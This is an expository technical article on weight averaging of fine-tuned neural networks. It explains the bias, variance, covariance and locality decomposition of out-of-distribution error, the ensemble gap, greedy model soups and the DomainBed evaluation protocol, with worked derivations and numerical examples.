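# Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models: the bias, variance, covariance and locality analysis of out-of-distribution error

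## What does averaging fine-tuned models mean, and how does it differ from an ensemble?

Weight averaging combines several neural networks of the same architecture into one network, in which every parameter is the mean of the corresponding parameters in the originals. Developers mostly apply it to models fine-tuned from a common starting point. The combined model is often more accurate than any of the originals, especially on data that differ from the training data. Weight averaging belongs to a family of techniques called model merging. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) judge that model merging has gone from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development within two years.

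The models' common starting point is a set of pretrained weights. A developer gets these by training a network on a large general dataset, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet or pairs of images and captions from the web. Fine-tuning then continues the training from these weights on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The result depends on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of data augmentation. Developers therefore usually fine-tune many times with different settings, keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data, and discard the rest. Weight averaging also uses the models they would have discarded.

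The main interest of the method lies in out-of-distribution error, meaning error on data from a distribution other than the one that supplied the training data. Such data are common in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, give the example of systems trained on one hospital's medical data that fail at other health centres. To state the quantity exactly, let $f(x,\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, let $p_S$ be the source distribution behind the training data and let $p_T$ be the target distribution at test time. The error on the target is

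$$\mathcal{E}_T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(f(x,\theta),y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct output and $\ell$ is a loss, such as the squared difference between the two. This notation follows Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the paper behind the analysis that the following sections examine. They also use the term "learning procedure" for everything that determines a trained model: the sample of training data, the initialization, the hyperparameters, the order of the data and any other randomness.

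### Two ways to combine the same models

Suppose a developer has $M$ fine-tuned models, here called members, with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. Weight averaging takes the mean first and runs the network afterwards:

$$f_{\text{WA}}(x)=f\Big(x,\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\Big).$$

A prediction ensemble runs every member and takes the mean of the outputs:

$$f_{\text{ENS}}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f(x,\theta_m).$$

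Training takes the same amount of compute in both cases, since both need all $M$ members. At test time, the ensemble keeps $M$ networks in memory and makes $M$ forward passes (computations of an output from an input) for each input, whereas the averaged model is a single network and makes one. An ensemble of twenty members therefore needs twenty times as much compute to classify each image.

If a model's output were linear in its weights, averaging the weights of several models would give the same result as averaging their outputs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that this happens when fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer. But deep networks as a whole are not linear in their weights, so there is no general reason to expect the mean of two good sets of weights to be good.

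Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. Take networks with one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which multiplies $x$ by a weight and replaces negative results with zero. In the first network, the input weights are $(1,-1)$ and the output weights are $(1,-1)$, so the output is $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, which equals $x$. The second network has the same two units in the opposite order, with input weights $(-1,1)$ and output weights $(-1,1)$, so it also outputs $x$. An ensemble that averages their predictions therefore outputs $x$ too. Averaging their weights instead makes every weight zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

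Larger networks have far more of these equivalent orderings. Song and Zheng count $(n!)^L$ arrangements of the weights that compute the same function in a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, which is more than 3.6 million for a single layer of ten units. Two networks trained separately from random starting points will almost certainly arrange their units differently. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging their weights typically gives accuracy no better than an untrained network's. Fine-tuning from shared pretrained weights largely avoids this problem, because each hidden unit starts with the same role in every model and tends to keep it. This makes averaging possible, but it does not by itself explain why the averaged model should beat the individual models on unfamiliar data.

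A natural yardstick for the averaged model is the ensemble that it replaces. The ensemble gap is the error of the weight-averaged model minus the error of the prediction ensemble of the same members:

$$\text{ensemble gap}=\mathcal{E}_T(f_{\text{WA}})-\mathcal{E}_T(f_{\text{ENS}}).$$

A positive gap is the extra error from using the averaged model, which takes less compute to run than the ensemble. A negative gap means that the averaged model is also more accurate. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, compared the two on pairs of fine-tuned models and found that the ensemble was usually slightly more accurate on ImageNet and the averaged model more accurate on shifted versions of it. The gap does not measure how much either combination improves on the individual models. In the same comparison, pairs trained with very small learning rates had a gap close to zero, but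 neither combination did particularly well.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The analysis by Ramé and colleagues gives different predictions for two ways that test data can differ from training data. They take the distinction from *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021).

Diversity shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and testing, so that $p_S(X)\neq p_T(X)$. It occurs, for example, when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and horses is tested on pencil sketches of them. The labels still apply, but nothing in the training set looked like the sketches.

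Correlation shift is a change in how labels depend on inputs, so that $p_S(Y\mid X)\neq p_T(Y\mid X)$. Suppose nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. A classifier can then do well by using the ground to tell them apart. If the test photographs mostly show cows on beaches and camels in meadows, this shortcut fails, although grass and sand both appeared in training. The standard artificial example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour is correlated with the label in the training data, and the correlation reverses in the test data.

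There is a wrinkle in the second definition. If $X$ means the whole photograph, a cow on a beach carries the label "cow" in both distributions, and strictly speaking $p(Y\mid X)$ has not changed. What has changed is the probability of "cow" given sand. Ye and colleagues deal with this by defining both shifts over features $z$ that do not cause the label, such as background or drawing style. They divide these features into a set $\mathcal{A}$, whose members have zero probability in one of the two distributions, and a set $\mathcal{B}$, whose members occur in both. The sizes of the shifts are then

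$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{A}}\big|p_S(z)-p_T(z)\big|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{B}}\sqrt{p_S(z)\,p_T(z)}\;\sum_{y}\big|p_S(y\mid z)-p_T(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

In the example above, pencil strokes belong to $\mathcal{A}$ and sand belongs to $\mathcal{B}$. The square root keeps rare features from counting for much. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

Papers use different terms for these shifts. Ramé and colleagues also call diversity shift "covariate shift" and correlation shift "concept shift", while *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models, describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Real datasets can contain both kinds of shift, but Ye and colleagues estimated that most of the existing benchmarks they examined had a lot of one and little of the other.

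### How the method developed

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging an optimizer's successive positions to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, well before it was common in deep learning.

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, revived averaging along a single training run under the name stochastic weight averaging, or SWA. They first train a network in the ordinary way, often for about three quarters of the normal schedule. They then continue with a learning rate that stays high or rises and falls in cycles, so that the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and the final model is the mean of these checkpoints. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes,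 the individual checkpoints were only about 65% accurate, while their average reached 81.7%. SWA grew out of an ensemble method that averaged the predictions of such checkpoints, and its inventors presented it as a one-model approximation to that ensemble. Averaging along a single run is still in use. The released base version of the language model A.X K2 is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints of its pretraining, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

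Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) adapted SWA to unfamiliar test domains in *SWAD*. SWA usually averages fewer than ten checkpoints, and on small datasets some of these may come from after the network has begun to overfit. SWAD instead averages the weights from every training step between the point where the validation loss stops falling and the point where it has clearly begun to rise again. Cha and colleagues credited its success to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss.

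Another line of work began with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions that can classify pictures "zero-shot", without any fine-tuning, by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning CLIP on a dataset raises its accuracy there and often lowers it on shifted data. In their 2021 paper Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT, which mixes the two sets of weights,

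$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They recommend $\alpha=0.5$, an equal average, when a user has no better information. Only one of the two models in this mixture has been through fine-tuning, so it is a relative of the case treated here and not quite an instance of it.

The following year, many of the same researchers averaged models from entirely separate fine-tuning runs. In one *Model soups* experiment, they averaged 72 versions of CLIP from a single random hyperparameter search, fine-tuned with different learning rates, augmentations and training lengths. Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), which appeared the same year, performs nearly the same operation for a different purpose. *Model soups* questioned the habit of keeping only the best model from a hyperparameter search, whereas Ramé and colleagues, who introduced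 DiWA, wanted to average models that make different mistakes. They argued that models from separate runs differ more in their mistakes than checkpoints from one run. They also introduced the decomposition of the averaged model's expected error into bias, variance, covariance and a locality term for the distance between the individual models and their average.

### Choosing which members to average

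Uniform averaging, the simplest recipe, fine-tunes $M$ models from the same pretrained weights and takes the mean of their weights. The averaging step needs no validation data. Its weakness is that it includes bad runs, such as those with a learning rate that was much too high.

Greedy selection filters the members first. Wortsman and colleagues call the result a greedy soup, and the "restricted" version of DiWA follows the same steps:

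1. Measure the accuracy of every member on held-out validation data and sort the members from best to worst.
2. Begin with the best member alone.
3. Take the next member on the list, average its weights with those of all the members kept so far, and measure the validation accuracy of the resulting network.
4. Keep the new member if that accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise discard it.
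5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list. The average of the kept members is the final model.

Suppose three members score 80%, 79% and 74% on the validation set. Averaging the weights of the first two gives a model that scores 81%, so the second stays. Adding the third lowers the score to 80.5%, so the third is dropped. If adding it had raised the score to 81.5%, it would have stayed despite its low score on its own. The final model cannot do worse than the best single member on the validation set, because the procedure starts from that member and rejects any addition that lowers the score.

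That guarantee covers only the validation data, which normally come from the training distribution. With the 72 CLIP models, greedy selection beat uniform averaging on ImageNet itself (81.0% against 80.0%) but did slightly worse on the average of five shifted test sets (50.8% against 51.5%). A model that adds nothing on the validation data may still help on shifted data, and greedy selection cannot detect this.

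### The DomainBed protocol

Much of the evidence about weight averaging under distribution shift comes from a test suite called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built it because earlier papers had used such different datasets, architectures and selection rules that their results weren't comparable. Each DomainBed dataset consists of several domains with the same classes. In PACS, for instance, the domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the seven classes include dogs and horses.

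An experimenter testing on PACS might hold out the sketches and train on the other three domains. The experimenter randomly splits each training domain into 80% of the images for training and 20% for validation, then trains 20 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters. The experimenter selects the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation images from the three training domains, and only then records its accuracy on sketches. The experimenter repeats this with each of the other domains held out and reports the mean accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the process three times with new random choices to obtain error bars.

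The important restriction is on model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept choosing hyperparameters by their accuracy on sketches as a valid benchmark method, because that information would be missing in a real deployment. Under their rules, ordinary training that minimizes the average error over all the training images did as well as or better than the specialised algorithms of the time, so a new method has to beat this baseline.

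Weight averaging fits this protocol easily because the search already produces 20 models for every hidden domain and discards 19 of them. Ramé and colleagues averaged either all 20 or a greedy selection from them. They also averaged all 60 models from three different data splits. They could not use greedy selection for this larger average because one model's validation images are among another's training images.

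In the five real-image DomainBed datasets that Ramé and colleagues used, the domains differ mainly in what the pictures look like, and diversity shift dominates. A high score on these datasets is good evidence that a method can handle new kinds of image, but very little evidence that it can handle a shortcut learned in training that no longer works.

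## How does an ensemble's error split into bias, variance and covariance?

An exact formula gives the expected squared error of a prediction ensemble in terms of its members' bias, variance and covariance. The same formula holds for the weight-averaged model up to a remainder, the locality term, so the ensemble is the simpler case to start with.

### The error of one model

Take a single test input $x$ whose correct output is the number $y$. If a developer fine-tuned a model many times, with a new learning procedure each time, the prediction $f$ for this input would come out differently each time. Let $\bar f=\mathbb{E}[f]$ be the average prediction over learning procedures. Adding and subtracting $\bar f$ inside the square gives

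$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big]=(y-\bar f)^2+2\,(y-\bar f)\,\mathbb{E}[\bar f-f]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big].$$

The middle term is zero, because $\bar f$ is the average of $f$. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big]=\underbrace{(y-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias is how far the average prediction is from the true value, and the variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average. The derivation assumes noiseless labels. Noisy labels would only add a constant that no model can remove (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005, *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*).

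The split holds at every test input $x$, including inputs from the target distribution, so it also holds after averaging over all target inputs. The average in the formula is over learning procedures, which draw their training data from the source distribution, and it places no restriction on where $x$ comes from. A distribution shift can change the size of the two terms, but the formula stays valid.

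### The error of an ensemble

Suppose that an ensemble's $M$ members make predictions $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for the same input, and that their learning procedures are identically distributed. The members can still have different hyperparameters. For example, twenty runs whose learning rates all come from the same random search qualify, because each run had the same chance of getting any particular learning rate.

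The ensemble is a predictor in its own right, so its error is also its squared bias plus its variance. The bias is the same as before, because every member has the same expected prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{ENS}}]=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[f_m]=\bar f.$$

If fine-tuning runs predict 0.2 too low on average, the mean prediction of twenty runs will also be 0.2 too low on average. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it does not reduce the bias, which is the error common to all learning procedures.

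The variance does change. Writing out the square of the mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{ENS}}-\bar f)^2\big]=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-\bar f)(f_j-\bar f)\big].$$

This sum has $M^2$ terms. In $M$ of them $i=j$, and each of these equals the variance of one member. The other $M(M-1)$ terms each pair two different members and equal their covariance. (If some pairs are more alike than others, "covariance" here means the average over pairs.) The result is

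$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f_{\text{ENS}})^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}.$$

Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, introduced this decomposition to machine learning, with a further term for label noise. Brown, Wyatt and Sun (2005), in *Between Two Extremes*, examined decompositions of the ensemble's objective function and applied their analysis to classifiers that average probability estimates. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo found an equivalent formula in Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. In a portfolio, spreading money over more shares lowers the risk, but only down to the risk that the shares have in common.

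The covariance can never exceed the variance. To see this, consider the expected squared difference between two members:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i-f_j)^2\big]=2\,(\text{var}-\text{cov}).$$

The left side can't be negative, so $\text{cov}\le\text{var}$. The two are equal only if the members always agree, in which case the ensemble is no better than one model. It also helps to rearrange the ensemble's error as

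$$\text{bias}^2+\text{cov}+\frac{\text{var}-\text{cov}}{M}.$$

More members shrink only the last term. However large the ensemble, the squared bias and the covariance remain.

Averaging can reduce bias when members come from different distributions. If one kind of model predicts 0.2 too high on average and another 0.2 too low, an equal mixture has no bias. This cancellation doesn't happen among runs from a single hyperparameter search, because they all have the same expected prediction.

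### A numerical example

In a simple example, the correct output is 1, the average prediction is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the correlation between two members is one third. The squared bias is then 0.04, the variance 0.09 and the covariance 0.03.

| Members | Squared bias | Variance part | Covariance part | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
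| 5 | 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.0045 | 0.0285 | 0.073 |
| Limit for large $M$ | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Adding a second member gives half of the possible improvement, and twenty members give 95% of it. Another forty would lower the error only from 0.073 to 0.071. Reducing the covariance from 0.03 to 0.01 would help much more, lowering the error with twenty members to 0.054 if the other terms stayed the same.

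### What the members share

Covariance arises because members have things in common. If every member had its own training data, pretrained network and independent settings, the covariance would be zero, and the error in the example would tend to 0.04. But the fine-tuned models that a developer wants to average start from the same pretrained weights and usually train on the same data. If the pretrained network represents a certain kind of image badly, all the members will tend to get those images wrong.

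This shared error counts as covariance or bias depending on what the analysis holds fixed. Let $g$ be everything the members share, and let $\mu_g=\mathbb{E}[f\mid g]$ be the average prediction over all runs with that shared part. If the runs are independent given $g$, their covariance is the variance of $\mu_g$, which measures how much the average prediction would change if the developer had started with a different dataset or pretrained network.

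Now hold $g$ fixed instead. The members no longer have any covariance, because nothing that they share can vary. The error hasn't gone away, though. It is now part of the bias, since every run with this $g$ is off by the same amount on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[(y-\mu_g)^2\big]=\text{bias}^2+\text{cov}=0.04+0.03=0.07.$$

The variance around $\mu_g$ is $0.09-0.03=0.06$. The expected error of the ensemble is therefore $0.07+0.06/M$, which again gives 0.13 for one model, 0.082 for five and 0.073 for twenty.

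Both versions are correct, but they suit different questions. The first is better for working out how much error would disappear if the members had less in common. A developer who has already chosen a dataset and a pretrained network, and only wants to know whether more runs are worthwhile, needs the second. Averaging doesn't reduce bias in either version, but the bias is 0.04 in one and 0.07 in the other.

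Ramé and colleagues define the terms of their decomposition over whole learning procedures, but they hold the source dataset and the initialization fixed when they later derive a formula for how variance grows under diversity shift. The variance in that formula corresponds to the 0.06 in the example, not the 0.09, so the formula doesn't cover the variation that the members share.

Giving members less in common can also raise their bias. Meir, in *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*, worked out the exact trade-off for linear regression. When he split a dataset into separate parts and trained one estimator on each, the covariance vanished, but the bias generally rose because each estimator saw fewer examples. Splitting helped when data were scarce and noisy. Once the number of examples per input dimension exceeded the number of estimators, a single estimator trained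 on all the data was always better. Meir also considered estimators that all use the same data. With more examples than input dimensions, least squares has only one solution, so all the estimators are identical and averaging them achieves nothing.

### Measuring the gain from the members at hand

The terms so far are averages over learning procedures that a developer mostly never runs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a split that needs only the members that exist. For uniform weights it is

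$$(y-f_{\text{ENS}})^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y-f_m)^2-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-f_{\text{ENS}})^2.$$

The first term on the right is the average squared error of the members. The second, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity, measures how much the members disagree. Since the ambiguity can't be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the members' average, but it can be larger than the best member's. If one member is exactly right and another is off by 1, the ensemble is off by 0.5. Its squared error is 0.25, while the members' average is 0.5 and the better member's is 0.

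Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo worked out how this relates to the bias-variance-covariance split. For identically distributed members, the average error of the members has the expected value $\text{bias}^2+\text{var}$, and the ambiguity has the expected value

$$\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)(\text{var}-\text{cov}).$$

With five members in the example, this is $0.8\times0.06=0.048$, the difference between 0.13 and 0.082. Holding the shared part fixed gives the same number, because the variance and the covariance both fall by 0.03. The gain over the average member therefore doesn't depend on how the analysis divides the remaining error between bias and covariance. The name for disagreement between models does depend on how the models are used. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, counts it as variance when it is unclear which model to use, and as useful diversity when the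 models are combined.

Ambiguity is useful on unfamiliar data because measuring it requires no labels. A developer could run twenty members on unlabelled sketches and calculate exactly how much lower the ensemble's squared error is than the members' average. This wouldn't show whether the ensemble is accurate, because members that all make the same mistake have zero ambiguity, as they would if they were all correct.

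Increasing disagreement between members doesn't always reduce the ensemble's error. The formula subtracts the ambiguity, but the variance appears in both terms, so changes that make members disagree more can also make them individually worse. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) likewise notes that more diversity is certain to help only if bias and variance stay the same.

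Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, measured these quantities for decision trees that predict Californian house prices. As they added trees, the average bias and variance of the members stayed constant, and the whole improvement came from diversity, their name for the expected ambiguity. An ensemble of thirty trees of unlimited depth had an error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias. The 0.28 probably overstates the bias in the first sense above, because they retrained on random 90% subsamples of one dataset, and any two of these share about nine-tenths of their examples. Some error that would be variance with entirely new data is therefore counted as bias, as is any noise in the recorded prices.

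### Cross-entropy

Ramé and colleagues use squared error for simplicity, but image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy has a bias-variance split too, with a different kind of average at its centre. If $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, the central prediction is the normalized geometric mean

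$$\tilde p_c=\frac{\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log p_c]\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log p_j]\big)},$$

and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_y]=\underbrace{-\log\tilde p_y}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) applies the bias-variance split to a merger of two fine-tuned vision models, one for satellite images and one for traffic signs, and estimates the terms from 20 random training sets of each size. It treats the merged network as a single predictor, so its variance term doesn't separate the two models' individual variances from their covariance.

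For an ensemble, Wood and colleagues proved that

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity},$$

where the diversity is the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to each member's prediction. The members' predictions have to be combined by the same geometric mean. In a neural network this amounts to averaging the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. For members of the same kind, the bias again stays unchanged and the diversity can't exceed the average variance.

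This version has no covariance term. The derivation for squared error relies on the ensemble being a plain sum of its members, and the normalized geometric mean isn't one. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), squared error is the only known case with an exact bias-variance-covariance split.

Many ensembles average probabilities instead of logits. How far this lowers the cross-entropy below the members' average depends on which class is correct, as well as on how much the members disagree. Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and class B the rest. Averaging their logits gives class A a probability of 0.75, and the cross-entropy is 0.112 lower than the members' average whichever class is correct. Averaging their probabilities gives class A 0.7, and the cross-entropy is 0.043 lower if A is correct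 and 0.294 lower if B is. Wood and colleagues showed that averaging probabilities never makes the cross-entropy worse than the members' average.

### Zero-one loss

Accuracy is harder to split into bias and variance. It corresponds to the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Researchers have proposed several splits for this loss, but Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* lists serious defects in the earlier ones, such as a variance that can be negative.

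Heskes (2025) explains in *Bias-variance decompositions* why these attempts ran into trouble. He calls a split "clean" if its terms add up to the expected loss, the variance doesn't depend on the labels, and the bias depends only on a central label and a central prediction. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) derives such a split for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and KL divergence. Heskes proves a converse, that among continuous, nonnegative losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences have a clean split, possibly after an invertible change of variables. He concludes that zero-one loss and absolute error can't have one.

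Disagreement among an ensemble's members can make its accuracy worse. Suppose three classifiers choose between two classes by majority vote, and their errors on a given input are independent. If each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648, but if each is right with probability 0.4, the majority's probability drops to 0.352. The classifiers disagree equally often in both cases. Wood and colleagues proved that, for zero-one loss, the effect of disagreement depends on the label however the ensemble combines its members.

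The DomainBed results are accuracies, so the squared-error formula doesn't directly predict them. It is still a useful guide if accuracy tends to improve along with the smoother losses. In experiments on handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues compared the cross-entropy diversity of neural-network ensembles with their gain in accuracy over the average member. When only the number of members changed, the $r^2$ between the two was above 0.99. With ten decision trees of varying depth, where the quality of the individual trees also changed, $r^2$ fell to about 0.59.

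## Why can one averaged model stand in for an ensemble?

An ensemble's error can be split into bias, variance and covariance because the ensemble's output is the mean of its members' outputs. A weight-averaged model's output isn't such a mean, but it nearly equals the ensemble's output if the members lie close together in weight space. Ramé and colleagues prove this in a lemma and use it to apply the ensemble's formula to the averaged model. They take the central step from Izmailov and colleagues, who had used it to compare SWA with an ensemble of checkpoints.

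### Why the first-order terms cancel

Fix an input $x$ and write $f(\theta)$ for one number in the network's output, such as the score of one class. Let $\theta_{\text{WA}}$ be the mean of the members' weights and let $d_m=\theta_m-\theta_{\text{WA}}$ be the deviation of member $m$. The deviations sum to zero, because

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m-M\,\theta_{\text{WA}}=0.$$

Now suppose that the output has continuous second derivatives with respect to the weights. Taylor's theorem then gives each member's output in terms of the averaged model's:

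$$f(\theta_m)=f(\theta_{\text{WA}})+\nabla f(\theta_{\text{WA}})^{\top}d_m+O(\|d_m\|^2).$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The last term stands for an error of at most some constant times $\|d_m\|^2$ when the deviation is small. Taking the mean over the members turns the left side into the ensemble's output:

$$f_{\text{ENS}}=f_{\text{WA}}+\nabla f(\theta_{\text{WA}})^{\top}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_m\Big)+O(\Delta^2),\qquad \Delta=\max_m\|d_m\|.$$

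The sum in brackets is zero, which leaves the first half of Lemma 1:

$$f_{\text{WA}}(x)=f_{\text{ENS}}(x)+O(\Delta^2).$$

The members' outputs don't agree this closely with one another. The difference between two of them is $\nabla f^{\top}(d_i-d_j)$ plus terms of order $\Delta^2$, and the first-order part doesn't cancel. Halving all the deviations roughly halves the disagreement between members, but it cuts the difference between the averaged model and the ensemble to about a quarter. The averaged model can therefore approximate an ensemble whose members still disagree.

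Keeping one more term of the expansion shows what the $O(\Delta^2)$ hides:

$$f_{\text{ENS}}-f_{\text{WA}}=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_m^{\top}H\,d_m+\text{smaller terms}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the output, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_{\text{WA}}$. It measures how the output curves. If the output curves upwards along the line between two members, the mean of its values at the two ends is higher than its value in the middle, so the ensemble's output exceeds the averaged model's. For two members whose weights differ by $\delta$, the leading term of this difference in output is $\delta^{\top}H\delta/8$. Discussions of flat minima use a different matrix, the Hessian of the loss.

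In the second half of Lemma 1, a difference of order $\Delta^2$ in the outputs produces a difference of order $\Delta^2$ in the loss if the loss changes at a bounded rate as the output changes. Squared error meets this condition when the outputs and labels are bounded. Cross-entropy meets it as a function of the logits but not of the probabilities, because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

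### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the effect multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, giving $f=a\,b\,x$. At $x=1$ the output is $ab$. The formula for the remainder is exact here because the output has no terms beyond second order in the weights, and $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Hd$ is the deviation of $a$ times the deviation of $b$.

| Members' weights $(a,b)$ | Members' outputs | Ensemble | Averaged model | Ensemble minus averaged model |
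|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) | 0.96 and 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | −0.04 |
| (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 | −0.16 |
| (1.2, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.9) | 1.32 and 0.72 | 1.02 | 1 | +0.02 |
| (1.2, 1) and (0.8, 1) | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

With weights (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the deviations of the first member are 0.2 and −0.2, and their product is −0.04. Doubling the deviations makes the difference between the ensemble and the averaged model four times as large. With weights (1.2, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.9), the members' outputs differ by 0.6, but the ensemble and the averaged model differ by only 0.02, and this time the ensemble's output is higher. When only $a$ varies, the output is linear in $a$, so there is no difference. The distance between the members' weights therefore limits the size of the difference, but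 doesn't determine its size or sign.

The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their average outputs zero, as happened with the reordered hidden units earlier. The first-order terms still cancel, but the second-order term is as large as the output itself. In a deep network, where the output involves products of many weights, the second-order formula would also be unreliable when the weights are this far apart.

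### The four-term decomposition

The lemma compares two models on one input, for one set of members. Averaging its statement about the loss over target inputs and over learning procedures gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_T(f_{\text{WA}})\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_T(f_{\text{ENS}})\big]+O(\bar\Delta^2),\qquad \bar\Delta^2=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_m\|d_m\|^2\Big].$$

For squared error, the ensemble's expected error is the familiar sum of three terms. Substituting it yields Proposition 1, the decomposition at the centre of the analysis by Ramé and colleagues:

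$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_T(f_{\text{WA}})\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias, variance and covariance are those of the members' predictions, as for an ensemble. The remainder, the locality term, equals the expected ensemble gap by construction, so it can be positive or negative. Ramé and colleagues instead use the name for $\bar\Delta^2$, which is a squared distance and never negative. A developer can use this distance to judge how fast the gap shrinks as the members move closer together, but not to calculate the gap itself.

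The step from the lemma to the proposition also needs a condition that the proof does not state. The constant behind $O(\Delta^2)$ depends on the curvature of the network's output, which can differ for every input and every set of members. Averaging over inputs and sets of members requires a single constant that covers them all, or at least constants with a finite average. The proof does not rule out that the output might curve much more sharply for a pencil sketch than for the photographs in the training set.

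Adding members doesn't shrink the locality term in the way that it shrinks the variance part. Suppose that the members are independent given what they share, that their weights have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that $H$ is roughly constant over the region they occupy. The expected difference between the ensemble's output and the averaged model's is then about

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

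which grows from half its limit at two members to 95% of it at twenty. The trace adds up the curvature in each direction, weighted by how far the members spread in that direction. Upward and downward curvature can cancel. In the two-weight network, for example, the trace is twice the covariance of $a$ and $b$, so if the two weights vary independently the expected difference is zero, although individual pairs of members still show one.

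### Comparing the average with a single member

Subtracting a single member's expected error, $\text{bias}^2+\text{var}$, from the four-term decomposition gives the result that Ramé and colleagues call Lemma 3:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_T(f_{\text{WA}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_T(\theta_m)\big]=\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T}\big[\text{cov}-\text{var}\big]+O(\bar\Delta^2)\le O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

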